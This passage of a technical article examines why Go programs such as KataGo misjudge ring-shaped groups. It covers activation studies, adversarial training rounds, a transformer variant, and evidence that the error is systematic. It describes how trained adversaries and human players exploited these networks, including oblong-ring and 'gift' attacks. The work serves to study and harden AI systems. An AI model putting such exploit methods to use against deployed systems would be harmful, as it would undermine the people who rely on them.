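One test compared Latest with four earlier networks and four later ones, spaced about 250 million training steps apart. Only the two newest, checkpoints 559 and 580, had been trained partly on ring positions, and they evaluated some of these positions more accurately.

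This arrangement separates the effect of the ring positions from that of ordinary training. The oldest network, checkpoint 455, is about 1.02 billion steps before Latest, and checkpoint 580 is about 1.02 billion steps after it. When the researchers ran all nine networks on the closed ring from the human game, checkpoints 559 and 580 differed from Latest much more than the others did. If extra training alone explained the differences, checkpoints 455 and 580 should have differed from Latest by roughly the same amount.

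Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the researchers divided each difference by Latest's largest activation in the same layer. By this measure, the networks are similar up to around layer 11. Checkpoint 580 then gradually diverges from the others, more clearly from around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. Averaging each channel over the board first gives a similar result, and both retrained networks separate from the rest after layer 21.

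Wang and colleagues conclude that the retraining may have had little effect on the early layers, which would mean that KataGo misjudges the ring in later ones, perhaps around layer 21. This is a reasonable guess, but the comparison shows where retraining changed the network, which may not be where the error began. The retrained network's early layers may still count a ring's liberties twice, while its later layers have learned to ignore the inflated count. Small changes in early layers can also grow as they pass through the network. This part of the analysis uses only one position.

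The timing is compatible with double counting. In a ring of 20 stones, running totals from the two directions meet on the far side after about ten steps, or five blocks, and by layer 21 they could have gone round twice. An error that was complete after two or three layers would have been hard to explain this way. But the timing doesn't favour Wu's theory over many others, because a judgement about the whole board may well form in the later layers whatever method the network uses.

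### Two channels in layer 26

The researchers then looked at individual channels. In layer 25, Latest and checkpoint 580 have fairly similar activations for the ring from the human game. In layer 26, two or three channels differ across the entire board, most clearly M4 and K15. These labels presumably refer to positions in the researchers' plot, not points on the Go board.

The same two channels stand out when the ring changes and the network doesn't. Wang and colleagues ran Latest on both positions from the human game, and breaking the ring changed M4 and K15 most. The constructed pair of positions gave the same result with the sign reversed, because the sign depends on whose turn it is.

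The living ring also affected both channels, but less strongly. Neither channel responded unusually in the control pair, so a small edit alone doesn't explain their response.

Retraining and breaking the ring thus affect the same two channels. If each comparison had picked two of the 256 channels at random, the chance of both picking the same pair would be 1 in 32,640. The true chance of a coincidence is higher, since some channels probably vary more than others in every comparison, but the control pair makes it unlikely that this explains the whole result.

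According to Wang and colleagues, the response to the living ring is weaker because this group is safe with or without the illusion created by the loop. The response could also be weaker because of how the ring is broken. In the two pairs with dead rings, an enemy stone blocks the link, while in the living-ring pair the gap is open and KataGo could still fill it. If the network treats a nearly closed ring much like a closed one, breaking the ring this way would have less effect. Testing a living ring broken by an enemy stone would show which explanation is right.

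Wang and colleagues say M4 and K15 seem to be the part of the network that the problem affects most, and recommend them as a starting point for further study and perhaps for repairs. They do not call these channels the root cause of the error. The networks already differ substantially at layers 21 and 22, before the signal reaches layer 26, so M4 and K15 may only reflect a mistake from an earlier layer.

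The channels may not be specific to rings. A difference across the whole board suggests that they carry information about the whole position, and they might record who is winning. Breaking a dead ring changes the network's estimate of the winner, so it would also change such a channel. The reversed sign fits this reading. Wu describes KataGo's input as marking each stone as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, so an estimate of the chances of the player to move would switch sign with the turn.

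The control pair can't rule this out, because the edit in that pair doesn't change who is winning. A better control would use positions without rings in which one stone saves or kills a large group. If M4 and K15 changed just as much there, they would be recording the expected result. The appendix includes no such test. The network clearly processes closed and broken rings differently by layer 26, but no one has yet shown where the error starts.

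### Changing the activations directly

Wang and colleagues observed which of KataGo's activations differ between two positions, but they did not replace any of them to see whether the program's output changed. Du used this stronger method of replacing activations, called *activation patching*, to study how Leela Zero reads ladders.

In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board by repeatedly putting it in atari until it runs into the edge. A friendly stone in its path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape. Du made 50 pairs of boards, with one board in each pair with a breaker and one without, and recorded how likely Leela Zero was to continue the ladder. The geometric mean probability was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

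Du then ran the network on boards without a breaker but replaced some of its activations with those from the boards that had one. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers, a total of 1,805 numbers, produced 79.9% of the difference on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a drop from 39.7% to about 5.6%. This was enough to make Leela Zero largely treat the ladder as broken. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%.

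The same method could test M4 and K15 by running Latest on a closed ring with both channels' values taken from the broken version. If the value head then rated the position as lost, the channels would be carrying the error to the output. If its estimate barely changed, they would be a side effect. Repeating the test at earlier layers could trace the error towards its source.

Even a successful test of this kind would not reveal the whole calculation. Du identified 154 layer-and-channel combinations that help form the breaker signal, but together they reproduced less than half of its effect. Channel 118 also turned out not to be a ladder detector. When Du moved a stone so that the ladder no longer existed, Leela Zero's choice of move changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. M4 and K15 could be just as misleading if their response to rings is part of a more general function.

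### Reading out a liberty count

The double-counting algorithm is still a conjecture, because neither the edited positions nor the activation study measures how many liberties the network counts.

Researchers could train a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts some fact from a network's activations, to read liberty counts from ordinary groups, and then apply it to closed and broken rings with equal counts. If the network follows the adding rule, the reading should be higher for the closed ring and keep rising in later layers, while the reading for the broken ring settles. Since totals travel round a small ring more often than a large one in the same number of layers, the error should be proportionally larger in smaller rings, at least in those too big for the network to recognise as ordinary eyes. There is no obvious reason why a network that had only learned to treat closed shapes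 as safe would produce this pattern.

Such a probe may fail even if Wu is broadly right, because the network probably doesn't track literal liberties. In his comments on Du's study, Wu adds that the useful count can depend on the fight, so the same group may effectively have four liberties against one opposing group and six against another.

Wu also mentions known positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari. He takes them as a sign that networks combine many rules of thumb that nearly always work, rather than using a single correct procedure for counting. If so, several of these rules could together cause the error in rings, and the adding rule would be only a rough description of it.

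Wu therefore recommends looking for miscounted eyes before miscounted liberties. An eye count has to distinguish only zero, one and two or more, and an extra eye should affect the network's evaluation more clearly than extra liberties would. He says that his experiments with the programs' outputs suggest they make the same kind of error with eyes. This evidence again comes from the programs' behaviour, so it does not show how the networks do the calculation internally.

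Two participants in a research programme did preliminary work on how Leela Zero responds to atari, which could have helped explain the cyclic attack. Du says in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting did not get very far. Du still thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

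Other studies of Go networks address related questions but do not answer this one. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) uses linear probes and 10,000 annotated games to look for concepts from human commentary, such as atari and walls. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks down the output of KataGo's value network into the effects of particular combinations of stones. It finds that relatively few combinations matter, but most of these involve many stones. This method could help identify which stones make a ring look safe, but it would not recover a running total.

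A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that probes liberty counts inside KataGo or another Go network. The closest papers address other questions. *TReC* (2026) uses KataGo's internal values to measure the similarity between positions reached by different moves, in 680 positions from five games. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests whether language-based Go agents recognise atari, and uses KataGo only to select and evaluate positions.

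## What retraining and a different architecture reveal

If KataGo misjudges rings because they are rare in its training data, training on more of them should correct the error. KataGo's developers began adding ring positions in December 2022. If convolution causes the error, a network with a different architecture should judge rings correctly, and the researchers behind the attack later trained a Go program without a convolutional body.

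### Ring positions in KataGo's training

*Adversarial training* means training a network on the attacks that beat it. David Wu picked positions from the cyclic adversary's games with the attack already under way. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from one of these positions. KataGo played both sides as usual, and nearly all its other games stayed the same, which protected its ordinary strength.

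Wu also spent several hours making contrasting examples by hand. In a message that Wang and colleagues quote, he describes versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. These contrasts matter because a network trained only on doomed rings could learn to treat every large ring as dead. If the same ring wins a race with nine liberties and loses it with five, the network has to use the number of liberties to predict the result.

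The original adversary's win rate fell over the following months. It had won every test game against the last 60-block network from before KataGo's training included ring positions. A 60-block network from May 2023 had trained with those positions for only about the last 13% of its training steps. Against that network, the adversary won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) when KataGo did not search, none of 50 at 32 visits and none of 400 at 1,600 visits.

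KataGo's 40-block and 60-block networks improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data, as did a newer 18-block design with more layers in each block. If too few layers had been the main obstacle, the 60-block networks should have improved faster, so a shortage of examples is the more likely explanation. But this result doesn't show whether KataGo had learned to count a ring's liberties or only to recognise the kind of ring this adversary produced.

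### The adversary adapts

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the retrained networks, continuing its training from its existing weights. This took another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as many as the original training. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 (17.5%), but with so few games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

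The adversary still won by capturing rings of stones. In the researchers' sample game, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

The fine-tuned adversary also got worse against Latest, the 2022 network, with its win rate at 4,096 visits falling from 97.3% to 55.8%. The drop suggests that the adversary had switched to rings that the training positions did not cover well. If retraining had made KataGo somewhat better at judging all rings, an attack good enough for the new network should have worked at least as well on the old one. The adversary had also adapted to the new network's habits in the rest of the game, which may explain part of the drop.

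Retraining did increase the compute needed for the attack. Wang and colleagues stopped training their adversary because of a conference deadline, while its win rate was still rising. They roughly extrapolated that it would take about 10,000 GPU-days to reach a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had needed 1,206 GPU-days to reach 94% against the defended Latest network. They thought that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute.

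### Later KataGo networks

Tom Tseng and four colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the original attack, tested later networks in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a 2024 preprint published at AAAI in 2025. By then, online players had found other kinds of ring that fooled KataGo, and the developers had added these to the training too. The share of self-play games starting from ring positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, and the May 2024 network 4.7 times, measured by the data generated since the change.

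The researchers fine-tuned a new adversary against each of the two later networks. All the adversaries in this table attack rings:

| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The adversary for the December 2023 network started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained for another 1,098 GPU-days. This adversary nearly always produced the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining KataGo left fewer rings that worked reliably, and that this pushed the adversary towards one narrow strategy.

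In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary to the training data, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. The researchers then fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it learned to lure KataGo into a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games even at 65,536 visits.

The rising win rates in the table don't mean that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversary with the oblong ring was a better attacker. It won 35% of its games even against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. The researchers guess that the earlier adversary had happened on a narrow shape that was hard to improve. A low win rate may therefore reflect an adversary stuck on a poor strategy as much as a robust victim.

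The attack did not require more compute relative to KataGo's training than before. The oblong-ring adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, including all its earlier training, or 9% of the estimated compute for the May 2024 network. The original adversary had used 10% of the compute for Latest, estimated by the same method, which gives a higher figure for Latest than Wang and colleagues gave.

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand in 2023, also reproduced both attacks against the December 2023 network. The narrow recipe took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, while the oblong ring worked at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. A person can easily follow the plan of making the ring bigger, and KataGo had not learned to cope with it after a year of training on rings.

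### An attack without rings

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness in the December 2023 network that does not involve rings. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but here that move would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

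Wu found that the network's raw outputs did not change when he changed the repetition rule. He suspects that the network has overgeneralised, because the same shape is harmless in most games and the exact form of the rule almost never matters. He describes the mistake as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which explains why search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

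The difference also appeared when Pelrine tried the gift attack himself. It worked against KataGo without search but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The attack requires that KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search the next few moves carefully, and a person can't easily arrange both. A ring attack doesn't need this balance, because it works better the less KataGo searches around the ring.

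After KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack to the training data, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Nobody seems to have trained a new gift adversary against that network, so it is unclear whether KataGo learned how repetition matters in general or only in that particular shape.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers responded to attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues turned this into a repeated procedure, starting from Latest and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained KataGo against the current adversary until its results stopped improving, then fine-tuned the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and played the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

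In every round, KataGo soon learned to win more than 95% of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. The nine defence phases took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attack phases took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The final network was about 107 Elo points weaker than Latest at 4,096 visits but still far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

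The last adversary nevertheless beat the final KataGo network. The introduction to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports a 90% win rate, using 26% as much compute as the defence, but doesn't state how much KataGo searched. The detailed results give win rates of 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The 26% figure compares the adversary's total compute, 7,337 GPU-days, with the total for the final KataGo network, which includes the eight earlier adversaries because the defence needed them as training opponents.

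All nine adversaries attacked rings, but the group inside the ring varied. One adversary put a small living group there, and another used a very large group. Later adversaries formed the inside group with kos, and the last one settled on a small diamond of stones, which KataGo surrounded with a square. A human defends against all of these in much the same way, for example by capturing the inside group in time, but KataGo had to learn each new variation largely from fresh examples.

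KataGo seems to have learned something more general. Its networks from the first four rounds became steadily better against the adversary with the narrow recipe, which none of them had met in training. The improvement then levelled off, and that adversary won only 5% of its games against the final network.

Two other adversaries attacked the final network without training against the intermediate versions. One was the adversary mentioned earlier, which started from an early checkpoint and turned to rings. It won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the original cyclic adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Rings in general had therefore become harder to exploit when KataGo searched more. But the last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% even at 65,536 visits, so some rings were still effective.

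### A network without a convolutional body

To test whether convolution causes the error, Tseng and colleagues replaced the main body of KataGo's network with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into patches of two by two points. In each layer, every patch can draw information directly from any other patch, and the network learns which patches to draw on. Information from the far side of a ring can therefore arrive in one layer instead of moving point by point.

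The network had 16 such layers and kept KataGo's inputs and output layers. It learned from self-play, so it can't have copied the error from the games of convolutional programs. Training took 563 GPU-days. The researchers estimate its rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record at the time, and 3974 with 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

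The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against convolutional KataGo networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting, and found this the easiest of his new attacks. However, training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer.

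A single edited position gives clearer evidence about the cause. On an 11 by 11 board, the researchers constructed a winning position for Black that contained a ring. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% over ten trials. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%. Earlier tests had found that KataGo responded to a broken ring in the same way. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the closed ring correctly, giving White 6.5%.

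One hand-made position can't show how often the transformer makes this mistake, but the adversary's results make it unlikely that the mistake is rare. The transformer also lost to its adversary on 13 by 13 boards, which weakens the objection that 16 layers are too few to follow a large ring. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

The researchers also trained a small convolutional network in a similar way for comparison. The adversary that had specialised against the transformer beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited was not unique to transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust. Both networks became more vulnerable as ordinary self-play made them stronger.

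### What the double-counting account can still explain

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. More precisely, a network without a convolutional body can also have it, though convolution may still make the wrong rule easier to learn.

ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, offers some support for this. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) introduces the design and reports that it handles circular patterns on the full-sized board. According to Tseng and colleagues, a 2024 paper on ResTNet found it more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on ring positions from the original adversary, but still vulnerable. That test doesn't measure how ResTNet would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

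The transformer result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on distance, because a transformer does not have to pass running totals from stone to stone.

The network still has to determine which stones belong to the same group. Two black stones on opposite sides of the board may look the same whether or not a chain connects them, so the network has to check the stones in between. One way to do this is to pass totals between neighbouring patches. In the earlier example, the 20-stone ring along the sides of a six-by-six square could cover as few as eight patches. If a total moved one patch per layer, it could go round the ring twice in 16 layers and include every liberty more than once.

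The result does not contradict Wu's other point that rings are too rare in training to correct a wrong rule. KataGo improved after training on a small number of ring positions, which supports this point.

It is unknown whether the transformer keeps running totals. The double-counting explanation is also harder to test once it no longer depends on convolution, because many kinds of networks could learn many different faulty rules.

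Tseng and colleagues point out that self-play may still be a cause of the vulnerability, but their experiment doesn't isolate it because the transformer and the convolutional networks all learned through self-play. A better test would use a program of similar strength trained another way, for instance against a varied population of opponents.

### The many kinds of ring fight

Wu thinks the attack on the transformer looks different from the original one largely by accident, and he objects to treating the difference as a sign that transformers have their own kind of weakness. Once an adversary finds a ring that works, further training tends to perfect that ring rather than find others.

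There are many kinds of ring to find. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. Its stones may be solidly or loosely connected. Some of its liberties may depend on a ko, and others may need a preparatory move before the opponent can fill them. There may also be a second ring inside the first. These choices give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the number of liberties of each group.

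Wu says that ordinary races between groups are just as varied, and that professionals who have studied them all their lives still find some difficult. Self-play covers those races fairly well because they come up constantly. But too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings, and self-play contains too few rings for the network to learn the rest separately.

This explains why fixing one attack left KataGo open to others. It also means a failed attack is weak evidence that the flaw has been repaired. The original adversary won none of its 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits, but those games tested only the kinds of ring it could produce, and a slightly different adversary soon found other kinds.

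Wu's argument is slightly at odds with his own double-counting theory. If one faulty count caused all the errors, correcting it should have improved KataGo's judgement of nearly every ring at once. The separate weaknesses he describes suggest instead that KataGo relies on several partly independent rules. Both views could be right if the faulty count remains and retraining has added exceptions for the rings KataGo has seen. That would also fit the earlier finding that retraining changed the network's later layers most, but so would a proper repair in those layers.

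### Telling a repaired rule from memorised cases

Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities using new ring positions that differ from KataGo's training examples in a controlled way. They would vary the ring's size, its place on the board and the group inside it, and prepare a closed and a broken version of each position with the same liberties.

Suppose KataGo's ring is in a capturing race with the stones around it, which have seven liberties. If only liberties matter and it is KataGo's turn, KataGo wins if its ring has seven liberties and loses if the ring has six. A network that counts liberties correctly should change its evaluation between six and seven for both closed and broken rings, including rings larger than any in its training.

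If the retrained network had memorised cases, it would judge the change correctly for familiar rings and become less accurate as the positions grew less familiar. It might instead have learned only that large rings are dangerous, in which case it would beat the old adversary but also rate many safe rings as lost. The test set needs living rings as well as doomed ones, because doomed rings alone would not reveal this error.

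Testing on fixed positions, as in Wu's hand tests, would prevent the victim's style of play from affecting the result. Matches against newly trained adversaries are still necessary, because the people choosing the positions may not think of the ring that the victim mishandles.

KataGo seems to have learned to judge a wider range of rings without learning a rule that covers them all. A correct rule should not have failed when the ring became larger and oblong. But memorisation alone would not easily explain why KataGo improved against an adversary it had never met, or why attacks on the network from the nine rounds so often failed when it searched more. Nobody appears to have published the controlled test that would settle this.

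### KataGo's networks in 2026

The May 2024 network is the newest official KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. Larger 28-block networks were already available, and KataGo's training site dates the first one to 2 May 2024. The researchers left them out because running them would have required merging a new version of KataGo into their modified copy.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. According to its release notes, version 1.16.5, from May 2026, fixed bugs and improved support for Apple computers. By early August 2026, the project had released transformer-based networks, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a game-analysis service that had switched to them. Later that month, KaTrain, a free program for studying Go, updated its built-in copy of KataGo to version 1.18.1.

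AI Sensei reports that, with the same amount of search, the new networks give stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. This is the company's description of its own service, and it doesn't mention rings. The earlier experiment suggests that switching to a transformer won't remove the weakness by itself. But the transformer in that experiment trained without KataGo's special ring positions, while the new networks have presumably trained on years of data that include them, so the new networks may be much harder to attack.

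A limited search found no published test of the cyclic attack on KataGo's 28-block or transformer networks, and no new adversary trained against either. It is therefore unknown whether the attack still works on the KataGo that people use in 2026.

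## Why the error is systematic and not random noise

Adding a small share of ring positions to KataGo's training made it much better at judging the rings it had trained on, but Latest, the 2022 network, remained vulnerable even with ten million search visits per move. If the errors were random, more search should average them out, and extra examples would have no consistent mistake to correct.

### Fixed error and noise

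KataGo's network gives the same output for the same position, apart from small effects of rotating or reflecting the board, so noise here means an error that varies unpredictably from one position to the next. Under the *noise hypothesis*, KataGo rates some rings too high and others too low, and the adversary wins when the rating happens to be too high. Under the *systematic hypothesis*, KataGo rates nearly every ring of this kind too high.

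In a simple model, each evaluation equals the true value plus a fixed error *b* plus independent noise with spread *s* (its standard deviation). The mean squared error of an average over *N* evaluations is then

b² + s²/N

For example, take a lost position, where the true chance of winning is 0, and an evaluator that outputs 1 nine times in ten and 0 the tenth time. Its fixed error is 0.9 and its spread is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The table compares it with an evaluator that has the same total error at the start, all of it noise. (A real win probability can't vary that widely, so the second row is only for comparison.)

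| Evaluator | Mean squared error, N = 1 | Mean squared error, N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.9, s = 0.3 | 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 | 0.81 + 0.00002 = 0.81002 |
| b = 0, s = 0.95 | 0 + 0.90 = 0.90 | 0 + 0.0002 = 0.0002 |

Averaging 4,096 evaluations removes almost all of the second evaluator's error and only a tenth of the first one's.

*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which a simple backgammon network was weakened by adding a large amount of random noise to its evaluations. When the program chose its moves by averaging over many simulated continuations, it improved greatly and played about as well as a much better program that looked one move ahead. The same network without the added noise also improved a great deal, so the simulations did more than cancel noise.

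*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to language models. It asks a model each question at least 30 times and measures the share of the error that comes from variance. The share is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. For the first evaluator in the table, variance accounts for 10% of the error before averaging and almost none afterwards. In the language models tested, including Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, the share rose the longer a model reasoned. If KataGo's error is systematic, it is a different kind of failure, because the program can examine millions of positions and still make the same mistake.

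### Why search is not simple averaging

KataGo's tree search stores the network's output for each position and reuses it, so a search with 4,096 visits normally adds a different position at each visit instead of evaluating one position 4,096 times. Positions in the same branch are similar, and the network's errors on them probably are too. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that search algorithms implicitly treat separate network evaluations as sufficiently uncorrelated and unbiased, although neither is guaranteed.

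Correlation changes the formula. If any two errors in a search have a correlation of *r*, the noise contributes

s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

to the mean squared error, and this never falls below r × s². With s = 0.95 and r = 0.9, the floor is 0.81, the same as for the evaluator with the fixed error. Within a single search, strongly correlated noise is therefore indistinguishable from a fixed error. The two differ only across games. If the shared error were random, KataGo would underrate about as many rings as it overrates.

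Unlike averaging, search can also read ahead to the capture. Once the ring is off the board, the network can no longer misjudge it, so its evaluation of the new position is roughly right. The search then passes this result back up the tree. Wang and colleagues note that with unlimited search KataGo would never make a mistake, whereas the b² in the formula never goes away. This is because the formula describes only the network's evaluations before the capture, not a search that gets past it.

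The search this takes grows with the number of moves to capture. If the search had to follow three plausible moves at every turn, a capture six moves away would involve 3⁶ = 729 lines of play, and one eight moves away 6,561. Real searches don't branch this evenly, but two extra moves can easily multiply the work several times.

### What the win rate would mean for an ordinary player

On the Elo scale, a player who wins a share *p* of games has a lead of

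400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

points. Since 0.973 / 0.027 is about 36, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against Latest at 4,096 visits gives the lead of about 620 points mentioned earlier.

The adversary's expected win rate can also be estimated from its rank against people, 17 kyu, which is below GNU Go's. Wang and colleagues estimate that Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, was 2,068 Elo points stronger than GNU Go. A player that far behind should win about one game in 148,000. Latest with 4,096 visits is stronger than Lee, so the adversary should win even less often against it.

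Elo predictions are unreliable over such large gaps, as Wang and colleagues warn in a similar calculation. But even if the prediction were a thousand times too low, the adversary would win fewer than one game in a hundred.

Frequent random errors by KataGo would not explain this gap, because a program that made them would also lose to other opponents and have a low rating. The scripts that played random or mirrored moves gave the defended Latest many chances to make mistakes, but they won almost no games. KataGo's mistakes depend on how its opponent plays, and the adversary plays the same way nearly every time.

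### KataGo's confidence during a game

In the games it loses to the adversary, KataGo typically stays more than 99% confident until just before the capture.

To follow this over many games, Wang and colleagues measured the *prediction loss* of KataGo's estimates at 4,096 visits. The loss is −ln(q), where *q* is the probability KataGo gave the actual result. A 50% forecast has a loss of 0.69 whoever wins, while a 99% forecast has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average loss was higher than in self-play for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves from the end. This is consistent with its estimates collapsing just before the capture, because games often continue long afterwards. In the typical game described earlier, the players made another 109 moves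 after KataGo's decisive mistake.

A noisy evaluator would be very unlikely to produce these forecasts. If KataGo's estimates of a ring varied at random around the truth, many would fall in the middle of the range or predict a loss well before the capture. Instead, they consistently stay close to a certain win.

But the high loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because KataGo has a winning position until its last mistake, in the sense that correct play would save the ring. A 99% win forecast on move 100 may therefore be an accurate judgement of the board even though KataGo goes on to lose. The value head learns to predict the results of games between two copies of KataGo, and such an opponent would rarely attack the ring. The clearest misjudgement is a high estimate made after the last chance to save the game but before the capture, when the position is already lost. That interval lasts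 only six to eight moves on average.

The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's during these games and were less confident. Its network is far smaller, but it had trained on games of this kind.

### Single positions with more search

Match results mix together different effects of search. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won, and ran the search again with more visits. Their Go expert chose positions where the good and bad moves were fairly clear-cut. The table shows in how many positions KataGo's first choice was correct, wrong or inconclusive (a move that only postpones the decision).

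| KataGo's visits | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the game) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Search clearly reduces the error, but far more slowly than it would if the error were independent noise. If the error were entirely independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.95, averaging about 90 evaluations would reduce it to about 0.1. In these games, KataGo used 1,600 visits and still chose the wrong move every time.

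The researchers also tested the six positions in which the capture was only three moves away. KataGo chose a wrong move in all six at 5,000 visits. It found a correct move in two of them at 50,000 visits and in five at 500,000. In the sixth, it failed at 1 million visits and succeeded at 2.5 million.

This much search can still miss a trap only three moves deep if the policy head also rates the key move poorly. In the search formula, an unvisited move gets a bonus of 1.1 × P(c) × √N, where P(c) is the move's policy probability and N is the number of visits to the position before it. Suppose, as an invented example, that White's trapping move has a policy probability of 0.01% and looks 0.04 worse in value than White's favourite move. The bonus reaches 0.04 only when √N is about 364, so the search would first try the trapping move after about 130,000 visits. An error shared by both heads can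 therefore keep the search away from the line that would correct it.

The length of the traps also suggests that the error is systematic. In the games the adversary won, the traps took more moves to end in capture when KataGo used ten million visits (a mean of 8.36) than when it used 1,600 (6.36). The adversary may have learned to set longer traps, or KataGo may have escaped the short ones, but both explanations depend on search correcting the error by reaching the capture. If search worked by averaging random errors, the distance to the capture should hardly matter.

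In the last test, Wang and colleagues took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win. They gave it a billion visits, around a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, and it chose a losing move in all five. If the errors were independent noise, averaging a billion evaluations would reduce a spread of 0.95 to about 0.00003.

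This doesn't contradict the eight successes at 500,000 visits. Those positions came from games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, while a search of a million visits had already failed on the final five. With only five positions, the 95% interval for the share of such positions that a billion visits would not solve runs from 48% to 100%. But the adversary wins about four games in five at a million visits, so positions where a search of that size fails are not rare accidents.

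### Differences between networks

An attack on one network often fails against others, as the adversary's changing results against checkpoint 39 showed, even though one might expect a systematic error to make it work on all of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that each network has its own weaknesses.

Later networks also differ in how vulnerable they are. The adversary that won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network won 51 of 400 (12.75%) against an 18-block network at the same 4,096 visits. Both networks had learned from the same pool of self-play games.

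Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of variance. Hägele and colleagues explain that in classical statistics, variance measures how much the result changes when someone retrains the model. In their study, they keep the model fixed and vary only the sampling and the examples in the prompt. An error that is completely consistent within one network can still be an accident of its training run.

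The ring error seems to be consistent across programs and in direction. David Wu found it in four independently trained programs, so averaging their estimates would probably not remove it. Networks differ in which kind of ring works best against them and how easily an opponent can produce it. These differences can change a win rate a lot without changing the direction of the error.

Wu's comments in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggest another reason for the differences. Few groups in training have extremely large liberty counts, so networks that overcount liberties in the same way may still differ in how the inflated count affects their final evaluation.

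### Estimates that swing back and forth

In some games, KataGo's estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss. Wang and colleagues show a randomly selected game in which it changes suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272. These swings look like noise at first.

The swings happened during a ko fight, where each capture can change which groups are in danger, so even a perfect evaluator might change its estimate sharply. The search may also find the capture of the ring on one move and miss it on the next. Some of the variation could still be random noise, since an evaluator can have both a fixed error and noise. For example, the first evaluator in the table is right one time in ten, although nine tenths of its squared error is fixed. The evidence supports a large fixed error with some variation around it.

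### Positions chosen by an optimiser

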